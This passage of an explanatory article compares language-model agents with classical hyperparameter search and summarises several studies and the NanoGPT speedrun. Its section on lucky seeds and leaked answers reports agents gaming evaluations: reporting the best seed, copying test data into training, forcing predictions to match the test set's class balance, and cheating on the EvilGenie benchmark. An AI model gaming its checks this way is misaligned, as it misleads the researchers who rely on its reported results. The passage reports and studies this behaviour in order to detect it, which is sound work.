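Another comparison, in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, favored the language model. It reached 0.9780 bits per byte on its tenth trial, while TPE's best result was 0.9808, on the 22nd of its 30 trials. The test covered one training setup, and TPE had only about a tenth as many trials as in the study by Ferreira and colleagues. A language model may therefore be most useful when only a few runs are possible and a classical method has little data to learn from.

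*When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) attributes the language model's apparent early advantage on tabular data to the default settings it started with. The model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points in cross-validation and no measurable gain on held-out data. Classical search with the same defaults caught up within a few trials and then moved ahead. Better starting settings can't explain the result in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, where both searches started from the same settings, but the finding is a good reason to check the starting point in any such comparison.

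A language model's knowledge of neural networks does not help it minimize an abstract mathematical function. *Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?* tested this case with five seeds. Language-model search beat random search but did much worse than TPE. A hybrid of language-model search and TPE had the best average, but its results varied widely between seeds, unlike Centaur's.

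Agents should have a larger advantage when the important choices are hard to express as numbers. Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*, analyzed 10,469 experiments in which two agents designed networks to detect collisions in dashcam video. Architecture accounted for 94 percent of the variation in performance and hyperparameters for 6 percent. But those shares depend on how widely the search varied each, and some of the available image-processing networks were very poor for video. After 50 experiments, the agents reached an average precision of 0.985, compared with 0.965 for new random designs. TPE chose only from designs the agents had already produced, so the study does not show how TPE would have done from scratch. Li works on the software that ran the experiments.

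*ATTUNE* (2026) tests an agent on much larger models, MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.5, but optimizes training speed rather than loss. With the same GPU budget for every method, the agent's average gain on MiniMax-M2 was about three times that of the best alternative, a Bayesian search that skipped settings likely to run out of memory. Speed is an easier objective than final loss because a short run can measure it. A five-minute search for lower loss can favor settings that learn fast at first but do worse later, as successive halving can. *AutoLLMResearch* (2026) addresses the problem of scale by training agents on experiments that need little compute, so that they can configure ones that need much more.

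Other researchers are adding classical search to autoresearch. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) gives the agent a surrogate and an acquisition function. When the agent invents a new mechanism for the training code, the surrogate gains new dimensions to represent it. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) also combines classical search with autoresearch. A surrogate could take over tracking past trials while the agent continues to change the search space.

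### Lucky seeds and leaked answers

A reader on Hacker News pointed out that one of the changes Karpathy's agent kept was a new random seed, 137 instead of 42. Changing the seed doesn't improve the training method, so a lower loss from it is just luck. In a GitHub discussion, another reader quotes Karpathy as saying that seed 137 did not help in a later run, and that a gain from a longer warmup did not reproduce either.

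The more changes an agent tries, the more luck can inflate its best result. If repeated runs of the same code vary with a standard deviation of 0.001 and an agent tries 100 changes that have no effect, the best will look about 0.0025 better than average. Classical searches also benefit from lucky runs, but those in the comparison by Ferreira and colleagues could not deliberately select a lucky seed, because the seed was not one of the 14 settings they could change. An agent that can edit everything, including the seed, has more ways to improve the score without improving the model.

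*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) lists several ways researchers have seen agents cheat. Agents edited the evaluation to report the best seed instead of the average, and added up to ten copies of the test data to the training data. They also forced a classifier's predictions to match the known balance of classes in the test set. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) cites the EvilGenie benchmark, on which two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, cheated explicitly.

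*BAITBENCH* (2026) measures this tendency with 180 machine-learning tasks that contain planted shortcuts. The agent can read the answers to a public test set, but its instructions forbid using them except through the evaluator. The agent attempts each task twice, once with only a request to maximize the score and once with an added warning against leaks and similar shortcuts.

Karpathy's fixed evaluation file makes it harder to alter the score directly, but it doesn't prevent gains that come from lucky seeds or from fitting the validation text over hundreds of trials. Repeating promising changes with new seeds would expose the lucky results, and testing on data the agent never sees would reveal much of the overfitting.

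### Agents and people in the NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, lets us compare agents' contributions with people's. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The research organization METR (2026) found that four of these records credited an AI agent along with a person. It rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate, but considered them similar to recent human contributions.

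One of the agents, Station, raised the lowest value in the learning-rate schedule and started training on shorter texts. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring one setting, a bug that people had missed for months. An ordinary tuner could have tried many values for that setting without finding out why none had any effect. METR cautions that the contest records only successes, and that nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used or how closely people directed them.
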